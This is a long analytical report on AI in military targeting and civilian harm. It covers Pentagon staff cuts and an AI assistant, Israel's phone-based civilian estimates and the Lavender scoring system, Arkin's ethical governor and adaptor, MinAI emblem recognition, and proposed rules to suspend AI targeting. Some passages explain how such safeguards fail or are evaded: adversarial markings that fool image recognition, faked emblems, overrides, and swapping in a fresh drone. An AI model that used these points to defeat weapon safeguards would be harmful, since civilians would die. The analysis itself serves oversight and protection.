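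By the deadline, the department had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives. The inspector general blamed the cuts for stopping and reversing progress, but some problems predated them. Components struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee in charge did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have.

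Elbridge Colby, the department's head of policy, replied that the department complies with the law because it has named a senior official for civilian casualties and the centre still operates with full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan, though a review of the policy was due by the end of 2026. The inspector general answered that naming an official is not enough, because the law also requires the official to develop the policy and oversee compliance with it. The annual casualty report describes the military as "steadfastly committed" to limiting harm and says it routinely follows stricter rules than the law of war demands.

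Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the centre until he lost his job in the cuts, thinks the inspector general was too lenient. In The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026), he calls what remains of the centre "a shell on paper" with no budget, authority or view of operations. Bryant has a grievance, but two serving officials confirmed the staffing figures to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) and said the remaining staff cannot investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike.

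Cooper's testimony to the Senate in May 2026 suggests the effect of the cuts. He knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after more than 13,600 US strikes on Iran. Airwars had recorded over 300 incidents in the war, though Israeli strikes may have caused some of them. When a senator asked about reports that 22 schools and several hospitals had been hit, Cooper said there was "no way we can corroborate that". However, the first step of the department's own procedure is to compare a reported time and place with its record of strikes, which requires staff but not access to Iran.

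#### The AI assistant

The centre built a prototype AI assistant while it was losing staff. It added its own reference material on civilian harm to AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, and worked with a company to connect the assistant to the Maven Smart System. In an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, civil affairs staff using the assistant validated "civilian environment information" in 97 per cent less time.

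Civilian environment information describes where people live and which buildings and services they rely on. Staff check it before or during operations. The exercise did not test whether the assistant could judge if a strike had killed anyone, though readers could easily think it did, because The Intercept's article describes the 97 per cent as time saved on "civilian assessments".

Faster validation could help protect civilians. One serving official told The Intercept that a related tool, which adds a civilian layer to Maven's maps, gave civilians a "better layer of protection". Staff who can check 33 sites in the time one used to take could work through old entries in a target database, including any school still labelled as a barracks. But a commander could instead use the time saved to approve strikes sooner, without checking any more sites than before.

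The department has published no error rate for the exercise. The 97 per cent figure is no evidence of accuracy, because an assistant that confirmed every entry without checking it would be even faster. A useful test would be to plant some outdated entries among the correct ones, such as a warehouse that became a clinic last year but is still listed as a warehouse, and count how many the staff caught with and without the assistant.

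Software may eventually do some of the harm assessment as well. The centre commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses on how to assess harm in a large war, where there could be too many strikes to examine one at a time. The study recommended using AI to analyse data, and suggested that such a war may require assessing harm across a whole campaign instead of investigating each incident separately. A campaign-wide estimate could include deaths that nobody reported, as the household survey in Gaza did, but the charity could not use it to find out whether an American bomb hit the farmhouse.

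## Israel's phone-based estimates of civilians in Gaza

The US military's harm assessments begin after a strike, but in Gaza the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly applied a numerical check beforehand. Software estimated how many civilians were in a building, and officers compared the estimate with a limit. Such a check can save those civilians, but only if the estimate is roughly right. The estimates relied on mobile phones, which people in Gaza had very little electricity to charge.

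Most of the details come from Israeli soldiers and officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

### From phones to people

On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. The military monitored the evacuation by tracking phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a command room in Beersheba with a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each one by how many residents had left. The system estimated the positions of more than a million phones from the towers they could reach. Officers told journalists that the map helped them decide what forces could do in an area and which weapons to use. An Israeli general told the New York Times on the record that the system was not perfect but good enough for making decisions, so the map's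 existence is not in dispute.

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what looked like data from this system in the source code of a public IDF website. For each block, the data included troop presence, the number of attacks so far, and population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The organisation could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used them.

It is less certain how the military used the phone counts in decisions about individual strikes. The New York Times investigated this in December 2024, interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct 7* (2024) reports that the investigation found the military had replaced the detailed surveillance of earlier campaigns with statistical models of phone use.

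Just Security's legal analysis *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains the reported method. The software compared phone and Wi-Fi use in a block with pre-war levels to estimate the share of residents still there. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as the neighbourhood, so if half the neighbourhood had gone, a building that normally housed ten people counted as five. Intelligence officers had described the same calculation months earlier in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, and one of them said the estimates were not always whole numbers.

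In a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald, a soldier said his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The unit estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed green, and the building could go to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it. The 25 per cent figure comes only from this soldier. Other sources told the Post that casualty estimates also used image recognition on drone footage, so phones may not always have been the only evidence.

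### How an outage empties a block

Imagine a block where 400 people live and the network normally detects 200 phones. Each phone then stands for two people. (These numbers are invented, but the ratio is realistic. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents and 1.04 million active phone subscriptions before the war.) After an evacuation order, 100 people leave and 300 stay. Then the power fails, batteries run out, and the network detects only 40 phones. The software calculates:

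40 × 2 = 80 people, and 80 / 400 = 20 per cent

This is below 25 per cent, so the block turns green as "mostly evacuated", although three-quarters of its residents are at home.

The software is really measuring two things at once:

reading = share of residents still there × share of their phones still connected

The 300 people who stayed would normally show 150 phones. The 40 phones showing are about 27 per cent of that, so the reading is 0.75 × 0.27, or 20 per cent. If three-quarters of the phones go dead, even a block that nobody has left will turn green. Failures on this scale were likely in Gaza. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel had cut the power lines, the only power station had run out of fuel, and much of the phone network was damaged.

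The same error affects the estimate for each building. If a building normally houses 40 people, the software estimates that 8 are there, when the true average is 30. A limit of 20 expected civilian deaths would therefore allow a strike on the building even though the true number is above the limit. Throughout this block, the software counts one person for every 3.75 present, so a limit of 20 would allow a strike on a building with 75 people inside.

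Restoring the phones would correct only part of this error, because people in danger often crowd together. Suppose the 400 residents normally live in ten equal buildings, and the 300 who stay move into the five that seem safest. Each of those five then holds 60 people, and the other five are empty. Even a perfect count of the block, divided evenly among the buildings, would put 30 people in each. One officer told +972 that Israel had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

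The people who stay may also have fewer phones than average. The soldier who spoke to the Post complained that the formula ignored children, and people too old or ill to travel may not carry phones either. If the software uses old population figures to estimate how many people normally live in a building, that adds another error. According to Just Security, more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after the census that matched the exposed data.

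An outage is fairly simple to tell from an evacuation, because phones that people take with them switched on reappear in another block, while phones with dead batteries vanish from all 620. In the example, about 50 of the 160 phones missing from the block should reappear further south with the people who left, while the other 110 would be nowhere on the network. A system that tracked most of the phones in Gaza could have detected this and marked the block "unknown" instead of green. The IDF has not said whether its software did so.

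### How many deaths officers could approve

Immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, Israel's military let mid-ranking officers order strikes on a wide range of targets even if they risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters summary of a New York Times investigation. The military also removed a daily cap on the number of civilians its strikes could put at risk. It later tightened the rules. Other accounts give a similar figure for the civilian deaths allowed per strike.

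| Target | Limit on expected civilian deaths per strike | Evidence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior militant, 2014 | 1 | Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser | NZ Herald |
| Strikes before October 2023 | 0 to 5 | New York Times investigation | Israel Hayom |
| Wide range of targets, from 7 October 2023 | 20 | New York Times investigation | The Nightly |
| Low-level Hamas member | About 15 | Soldiers' testimony to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli rights group | NZ Herald |
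| Junior militant, first weeks of the war | 15 or 20; for a time, 5 | Anonymous intelligence officers | +972 Magazine |
| Battalion or brigade commander | Over 100, on several occasions | Anonymous intelligence officers | +972 Magazine |

A Guardian report preserved in the AI Incident Database also gives 15 or 20 for junior militants, but +972 had shared its sources with the Guardian, so the report does not independently confirm the figure. The New York Times conducted its own interviews, though some of the officers it interviewed may also have spoken to +972.

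The IDF acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October and said its methods had consistently followed the law. It told +972 that it weighs the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each target, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It did not confirm a number in either statement. It is therefore well established that the rules became looser, and very likely that 20 was a common limit for a time. The figures for commanders come only from anonymous accounts.

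### Lavender and the 90 per cent figure

The limits governed how many bystanders a strike could kill, while Lavender, a machine-learning system, reportedly helped choose targets. According to +972, it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then identified people with similar traits, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. The list of potential targets reportedly peaked at 37,000 names.

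According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it by mistake. That is less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's other residents, so a tool can make that many errors and still classify nearly every civilian correctly.

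Nobody outside the military has seen the sample, and the 90 per cent figure could be too high. Affiliation with Hamas is a looser test than the continuous fighting role in the Red Cross's guidance, and one source said the training data included civil defence workers. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said his unit lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, which would be expected to cause more mistakes. The sample also tested only whether Lavender had marked the right people, not whether the army then found them. B. said most errors arose when a marked man had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home.

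If human review worked as B. described it, it could not have caught many of these mistakes. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the voice on the phone was male. The Post's sources said that reviewing a recommendation took longer, from three minutes to five hours. They also said that the army cut the human intelligence required to support a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any human intelligence.

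The IDF denies most of this. It told +972 that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that such tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. It also denied having a kill list. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the opposing accounts, quotes the IDF calling Lavender "simply a database".

That description is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. The presentation makes it likely that a scoring system existed, but it is not evidence about the error rate or the 20-second checks. Fortune (2024) could not verify +972's anonymous accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of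 AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge them without access to the systems.

### Can proportionality have a number?

The rule of proportionality requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage but sets no numerical limit on deaths, so two commanders with the same information could disagree. A written estimate and a common limit would make their decisions more consistent and give a reviewer figures to examine afterwards.

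Some of the people who used the Israeli systems make this argument. B. told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His account also suggests that the limits restrained attacks. When the limit fell from 15 to five, he said, attacks became very difficult because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home.

Measurement can also help lawyers decide whether a precaution is "feasible", and so legally required. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets feasible precautions as those whose benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Nobody can make that comparison without knowing how often a system is wrong. If 20 per cent of 1,000 proposed targets are civilians, a slower method that halves the error rate removes 100 civilians from the list,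 but if only 1 per cent are civilians, it removes five. Wolf uses Lavender as an example but notes that the facts are in dispute, and sees no inherent reason why AI should mistake civilians for targets more often than people do.

The main objection to a casualty limit is that it ignores the military advantage against which expected civilian harm must be weighed. Killing a militant about to fire a rocket at a town offers a very different advantage from killing a junior member asleep at home, yet +972's sources said the army applied the same limit to all suspected junior militants. Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that AI tools may reduce a legal and ethical judgement to "mere numerical computations". An attack expected to kill 19 civilians can fall within a limit of 20 and still be unlawful, and no improvement in the phone data would reveal this.

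A limit on expected civilian deaths can also become permission to kill up to that number. A US general, Peter Gersten, said that in the war against Islamic State the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. According to an officer in an Israeli target room, soldiers could kill 20 civilians alongside any Hamas member "even without special permission". Both armies used a numerical cut-off, but under the Israeli one soldiers could reportedly carry out strikes that a senior American officer would have had to consider first.

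An estimate is therefore more useful as a reason to stop and look again than as proof that a strike is lawful. Having one does not remove the military's duty to find out who is in the building. Just Security expects the IDF to argue that it had no better information early in the war, and that Hamas made precautions harder by using human shields. It accepts that this may be true of many strikes, but not as a general policy, because Gaza is small and Israeli drones watch it day and night. In 2002, an Israeli strike on the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh also killed 14 bystanders. An official Israeli commission later concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put enough resources into estimating the harm.

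### Comparing the estimates with what happened

Just Security describes how Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 a month. Spies had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. The estimate is famous because people could check it, and the IDF could also have checked many of its phone-based estimates of civilians in Gaza.

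Israel could have tested the phone readings without bombing anything. Analysts could have picked 30 "green" buildings at random and watched them by drone for a day, since even people who stay indoors usually have to fetch water. If most of the buildings had been full, the test would have shown that the colour code was unsafe. The soldier in the Post's account thought telephoning residents was more accurate than the formula, but that would not have worked in an outage.

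The number of people killed in a strike is a minimum for the number who were inside. If the software expected 8 people and 15 died, the estimate was too low, whatever the bomb's power. A death toll below the estimate does not show that the estimate was too high, because 5 deaths could mean that 5 people were inside or that 30 were and 25 survived. Comparing estimates with deaths across a few dozen strikes could have exposed a large undercount, whether it came from dead phones, crowded shelters or old population figures. Checking who had died could also have shown how often the intended target was away. One officer said a target was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the building with two other families inside.

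Finding people whom Lavender had wrongly marked would have been harder, because that requires evidence about what each dead man did.

By most accounts, the military made few of these comparisons. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died. The part of +972's investigation reposted by Green Social Thought reports that the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time. The air force told officers whether the building had blown up, but they often did not learn whether the target was dead. Just Security reports that even when the IDF reviewed its attacks, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed, although American and Israeli officials had warned that the method was inaccurate. The sources describe only one test of either system, the Lavender sample, and it did not cover the phone estimates.

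*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that Airwars researchers documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Some of the dead may have been fighters, and commanders may have approved some of the strikes knowing that many civilians would die. To find out which tolls were unexpected, outsiders would have to compare them with the estimates officers saw before the strikes, which only the IDF has.

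## Arkin's ethical adaptor: a weapon limited by its own record of harm

Israel's military rarely compared its estimates of civilian harm with what its strikes had done. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, built that comparison into the control software of a simulated armed drone. The software estimates the harm before each strike, compares it with the harm found afterwards, and switches off weapons as the total harm beyond its estimates grows. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) calls this total "guilt". *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) explains that the word refers only to a variable and does not mean the robot feels anything.

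### The governor's checks before a strike

The adaptor works alongside another program, the ethical governor, which sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons. The governor puts four questions to each proposal:

1. Has the drone identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Does any prohibition from the law of war or the rules of engagement apply?
3. Do the rules of engagement require an attack on this target?
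4. Is there a weapon and a release point that would probably destroy the target with an acceptable level of civilian harm?

The drone fires only if the answers to the four questions are, in order, yes, no, yes and yes. In one simulation, it found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the strike and reported to the commander which rule applied.

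In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the strike because a table in the prototype permitted some civilian harm for a target of that importance. The designers had made up the table's values for the demonstration.

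### How guilt builds up

After each strike, the adaptor adds up four kinds of harm, each multiplied by a weight:

added guilt = *a* × (weighted sum of harms + *τ* − *θ*)

Here *a* is a scaling factor, *τ* is an adjustment that depends on the operator's input, and *θ* is a guilt threshold set for each robot before the mission. The paper's worked example leaves out *τ* and *θ*, which amounts to setting both to zero.

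| Harm | Weight in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Casualties on the drone's own side | Infinite |
| Non-combatant casualties | 1 |
| Non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

The scaling factor is 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for a medium one and 0.5 for a high one. The same harm therefore adds half as much guilt on a high-necessity mission as on a low-necessity one.

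In the simulation, a drone patrols between two zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit in one zone after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage. Ground forces then find that the bomb killed two non-combatants, and the drone's own sensors show a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor calculates:

0.75 × (0 × ∞ + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

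The excess casualties count as 1 instead of 2 because the prototype scored the size of the misjudgement in steps. The formula also treats zero times infinity as zero. In standard computer arithmetic that product is "not a number", which never tests as greater than a limit, so a program that copied the formula literally would never switch anything off.

The guilt total of 57.75 exceeds the threshold for the most destructive class of weapon, so the adaptor disables the bombs. In the other zone, the drone has to use its Hellfire missiles, and again more non-combatants are hurt than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. The drone can still fly reconnaissance, but its guilt value cannot fall during the mission. Only an operator's override or a review after the mission can restore the weapons.

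Arkin wanted overrides to be uncomfortable. In *Ethical Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes a companion program that tells the operator why the robot is refusing to fire, requires two people to approve an override, and sends a message to military lawyers. The commanders who bypassed the age warnings before the Minab strike apparently faced no process as slow as this.

The weights make the adaptor far more sensitive to unexpected harm than to death itself. The two deaths contributed only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. If the deaths and the damage to the building had been within the allowance for the target, the strike would have added only those 1.5 points, and it would have taken 134 such deaths to switch off every weapon. The people in the taxi, whose deaths the governor had predicted and allowed, would have added very little to the total. Arkin and colleagues call the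 weights arbitrary placeholders, so the exact ratio means little. But in any version that mainly penalises excess harm, a commander can keep the weapons working by raising the allowance, much as Israel's military raised its limits after 7 October.

### What the adaptor needs to know, and when

To update its total before the next strike, the adaptor needs information on how many people the last strike killed, which of them were non-combatants, and what damage the weapon did. The designers expected this information to come from the drone's sensors, commanders on the ground and other intelligence.

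In the simulation, the adaptor depended heavily on people on the ground, because the drone detected the building but soldiers had to find the dead. Without them, the adaptor would have added 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 points, less than a third of the actual figure. The US assessors who examined the 2025 strikes in Yemen had no one on the ground to do this.

In the published design, the guilt value builds up over a single mission, which may end long before anyone counts the dead. An adaptor for a real air campaign would have to carry its total from one mission to the next. Suppose one does, and disables the weapon after receiving records of 10 excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the pre-strike estimates. The weapon causes 4 excess deaths a week. Observers record half of them, and each record takes 8 weeks to arrive.

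Nothing arrives for the first 8 weeks. In week 9 the adaptor receives 2 deaths from week 1, and it receives 2 more each week after that. It reaches 10 in week 13, by which time the weapon has caused 52 excess deaths. In general:

excess deaths before disabling = limit / share recorded + weekly deaths × delay in weeks

which here is 10 / 0.5 + 4 × 8 = 52. The table changes one assumption at a time.

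| Change to the example | Excess deaths before disabling | Week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 13 |
| All deaths recorded | 42 | 11 |
| Limit lowered from 10 to 1 | 34 | 9 |
| Delay cut from 8 weeks to 1 | 24 | 6 |
| Only a tenth of deaths recorded | 132 | 33 |
| 40 deaths a week instead of 4 | 340 | 9 |

Lowering the limit helps less than one would expect, because 32 people die before the first record arrives, whatever the limit. The last row matters most for AI-assisted targeting. When software speeds up strikes but counting the dead takes as long as before, the harm done during the delay grows in proportion to the rate of strikes. An eight-week delay is also optimistic for official findings, since the US military took about 16 months to publish its findings on Yemen.

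Under the published rule, a strike that nobody assesses adds no guilt. One remedy is to limit the number of unassessed strikes. The operator always knows that number, and it rises with every strike until somebody looks at the damage.

A limit on each aircraft also does little to restrain a fleet. In the simulation, the commander could have replaced the disarmed drone with an identical one whose guilt value was zero.

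### Two objections to Arkin's designs

One objection is that the force using the weapon also supplies the damage assessment. It wants to keep its weapons working, so it has the same interest in finding no harm as any military that investigates its own strikes. Arkin and colleagues do not address this directly. They answer a related worry about bad data by pointing out that the adaptor can only make the robot less destructive, and that its being able to stop using its weapons after unforeseen harm is "better than not having provided such a mechanism at all".

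That is true of a drone that would have flown anyway. It is less convincing if a government allows a weapon only because it has the adaptor. Guilt rises only when somebody reports harm, so if harm goes unreported, the drone remains as dangerous as before.

The other objection is that software cannot apply the law of war. Critics say autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people and so violate the principle of distinction. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the critics misunderstand the principle. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, consider the governor the most advanced prototype of its kind, but think that a program reasoning about everything the law permits, including proportionality, is more likely to introduce fatal errors.

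Arkin and colleagues reply that what the laws of war require and forbid is clear enough to be expressed in fairly simple logic. They also expect robots to eventually identify targets better than soldiers do, because robots will have more sensors, faster processing and data from many vantage points. They concede that the technology of the time could not identify targets accurately in most situations.

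Their reply works for the funeral, where the program only had to compare the target's position with a known cemetery. It doesn't work for proportionality, because the governor looked up the acceptable harm in a table. Whoever filled in the table had already made the legal judgement, without knowing anything about the particular attack.

### MinAI: blocking attacks on protected objects

Galliott and Scholz propose keeping only the easier kind of rule. Their design, MinAI (short for "minimally-just" AI), leaves the choice of target to people. The weapon carries a list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, and software that looks for protected symbols and signs of surrender. If the weapon unexpectedly detects any of these in the area it would hit, it abandons the attack and follows a failsafe instruction.

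MinAI doesn't use a casualty count, so unreported deaths and slow records don't affect it. Its errors are also less serious than those of a program that picks targets. If it misses a red cross, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software, and if it detects one that isn't there, the military loses a lawful strike. But planners may check less carefully because they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes.

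The stored list could help where information exists but does not reach the person firing. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) cites attacks on protected facilities at Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and al-Atareb, Syria, in 2021, even though the parties had received the facilities' coordinates. A weapon that stored those coordinates could have blocked the strike, provided the attacker had wanted such a weapon. At Minab, a stored list would have been only as accurate as the Pentagon's no-strike list, which was out of date.

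MinAI would not protect most civilians, because they carry no emblem and do not live at a listed address. It could also make the emblems less safe to rely on. If fighters learn that missiles avoid red crosses, they could paint them on military targets to prevent attacks. After a few such cases, commanders may switch the check off, and real hospitals would lose its protection.

Galliott and Scholz reply that this misuse is already illegal, and that investigators could expose it by checking new emblems against the Red Cross's information. That should work for a permanent hospital but less well for a field hospital that has just moved. They also restrict the software to *unexpected* emblems. If planners already know about a red cross and have concluded that it is fake, the weapon proceeds and the decision is logged. The same exception would allow an attack on a real hospital that planners wrongly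 believed had become a command post.

An enemy could also try to fool the image recognition. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put markings that looked like ordinary wear on a stop sign, and a neural network read it as a 45 mph speed limit every time. The test used neatly cropped pictures, which a missile would not have. When another team tried the same images on software that first finds the sign in the scene, the software recognised the stop sign every time. That result is reassuring only about one set of markings, and an enemy could design others against the software actually in use. Galliott and Scholz want more research, and they want the code and training images to be public so that anyone can look for weaknesses.

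*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* and a later article, *A Next Generation Protective Emblem*, explore emblems that machines could detect outside visible light. The later article considers encrypting and authenticating the signal to prevent forgery. Painting a cross would not be enough to fake an authenticated signal, but someone with a stolen transmitter could still do it.

### Tests and the argument in 2026

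There is little published evidence on how well software recognises emblems. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) illustrates a standard object detector, Faster R-CNN, picking out the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital, but gives no error rate. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, report that Australia's armed forces have run field experiments "showing the utility of this function", but give no results.

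Lewis and Ilachinski would have the software alert an operator instead of blocking the strike, because a symbol may be fake or the site may have lost its protection. They also suggest tools that do not depend on emblems. One would watch for people entering the target area, and another would compare the images behind the original harm estimate with newer ones, looking for signs such as extra cars beside a building. Either could help the unmarked family that MinAI does not protect.

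After the Minab strike, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* renewed the case for emblem recognition. It argues that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and that this falls short of the duty to take feasible precautions. It proposes pass/fail tests that software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Before deploying a system, commanders would also have to certify that it takes account of local aid groups.

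The article's opening incidents fit its proposal poorly. They are strikes on an aid worker's car in Kabul, a family's car in southern Lebanon, a World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza, and the Minab school. The convoy was visibly marked, but a charity's logo is not a Geneva emblem, and the article mentions no Geneva emblem in the other three cases. By the article's own account, software would also have to learn many organisations' logos, and recognising emblems is only a first step. Its claim that military training data leave out emblems is an inference, since outsiders cannot inspect the data.

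The proposed test would also need a pass mark. Testers would need about 300 images without a miss to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Those images should include smoke, dust, torn flags and steep angles, because a clean red cross on a white tent is the easiest case.

### What became of the designs

There is no public sign that any military has fielded the governor or the adaptor. Arkin developed both under a three-year, $300,000 US Army grant. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army, describes simulated prototypes and calls the guilt mechanism a proof of concept. As of the 2012 account, a planned component that would have turned the lessons of each mission into new prohibitions had not been built. When asked whether the Pentagon would use the work, Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in a project and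 "get little or no feedback".

For a time, researchers also applied these ideas to civilian robotics. Arkin told Robohub that the laboratory had developed a version of the governor for health care. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on robot ethics funded by the US National Science Foundation.

Arkin has more recently returned to weapons. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which he wrote with Wagner and two Lockheed Martin engineers, uses the convoy, hospital and taxi again, this time to test other autonomous weapons. With money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, they plan to simulate many variations of a mission and give each weapon a score, where 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 means that it barely meets the law. In a simulation the testers know exactly who died,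 so the scoring avoids the missing and late records that would severely impair the adaptor in a real war. For the same reason, a good score is little evidence of how a weapon would perform when nobody knows who died.

Athena AI, an Australian system, is similar to MinAI but has got further. According to the engineering magazine *create*, it identifies people and places on the battlefield and flags those that soldiers must not target, including hospitals and troops who have surrendered. A company leaflet (Athena AI, 2023) lists the Australian Army's headquarters and combat engineers among the company's customers, and mentions reviews by government defence scientists and Deakin University. The leaflet does not show that anyone has used the system in combat.

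## A proposed rule to suspend AI targeting after grave civilian harm

Arkin's adaptor would disarm one drone for the rest of its mission. Brian Hudson proposed a similar restraint for a whole targeting system in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, an article published on the website Foreign Policy In Focus in July 2026. He called on Congress to pass a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted strikes. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system would be suspended temporarily in comparable missions. Independent reviewers would examine the system's data and the approval process, and the government would have to explain publicly what part the system had played.

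The Minab school strike prompted the proposal. A stop rule could not have saved the children, because it acts only after harm, but most of the campaign was still to come. US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), and Hudson puts the campaign's total at 13,500 strikes. If each target was hit about once, a suspension on the second day would have come before more than nine-tenths of the strikes.

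### Where the idea comes from

Hudson borrows the idea of an "error budget" from software engineering, where it means a level of failure agreed in advance. If a website's operators promise to answer 99.9 per cent of requests, they can fail to answer 1,000 in every million. Once they have used up this budget, the engineers release no new features until they have found and fixed the problem.

The comparison is loose. The website stays online while the engineers work, whereas Hudson would suspend the targeting tool itself. A web server also logs each failure within seconds, and nobody in the company has much reason to deny it. Hudson's rule has no budget, since one grave incident would trigger a suspension. That is probably wise, because soldiers can come to treat a permitted number of deaths as an allowance, as some Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza.

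In April 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross made a related recommendation about decision-support systems, the AI tools that give officers analyses and recommendations. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* asks armed forces to review how these tools perform in use, including their effects on civilians. If a review finds a problem with reliability, safety or legal compliance, the force should suspend the tool until it has modified, re-tested and re-reviewed it.

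This could stop a faulty tool before it contributes to any deaths, which Hudson's rule could not. But the military's own reviewers would have to find the fault first, which might have taken months after the Minab strike. Under Hudson's rule, evidence from a hospital or a satellite company could be enough to trigger a suspension.

Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium under which states would suspend AI targeting without waiting for grave civilian harm. They would resume only when they could ensure reliable data, meaningful human control and systems whose outputs people can explain. Because the moratorium would not depend on casualty reports, false or missing reports could not affect it. However, civilians would lose any protection that a good system might offer in the meantime.

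Hudson's article does not define "grave", "credible" or "comparable". Grave harm could mean one strike that killed 50 people or ten strikes that killed five each. Comparable missions could be every AI-assisted strike in Iran, or only strikes on buildings whose database entries are as old as the school's. The narrower reading of "comparable" would leave most of the system running and still deal with the suspected fault.

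Someone also has to establish that AI was involved in the strike. US Central Command could not establish this for a fatal strike in February 2024. If a missing record counted as "no AI", the military could benefit from keeping bad records. Congress could avoid this by presuming that AI assisted the strike unless the military can show otherwise.

### What Congress has considered

No such rule was close to becoming US law in late 2026, although Congress was working on other limits, mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly defence policy bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

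The Senate text is the more detailed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it would require operators to be able to supervise a system and stop its use of force. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which could supply the missing evidence of whether AI had assisted a strike. A central repository would collect records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

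The House version would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to AI that supports or influences decisions about force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the analyst Bryan Clark calling this a "big change", because the directive would then cover mission planning. The House also wants a programme for reporting AI incidents.

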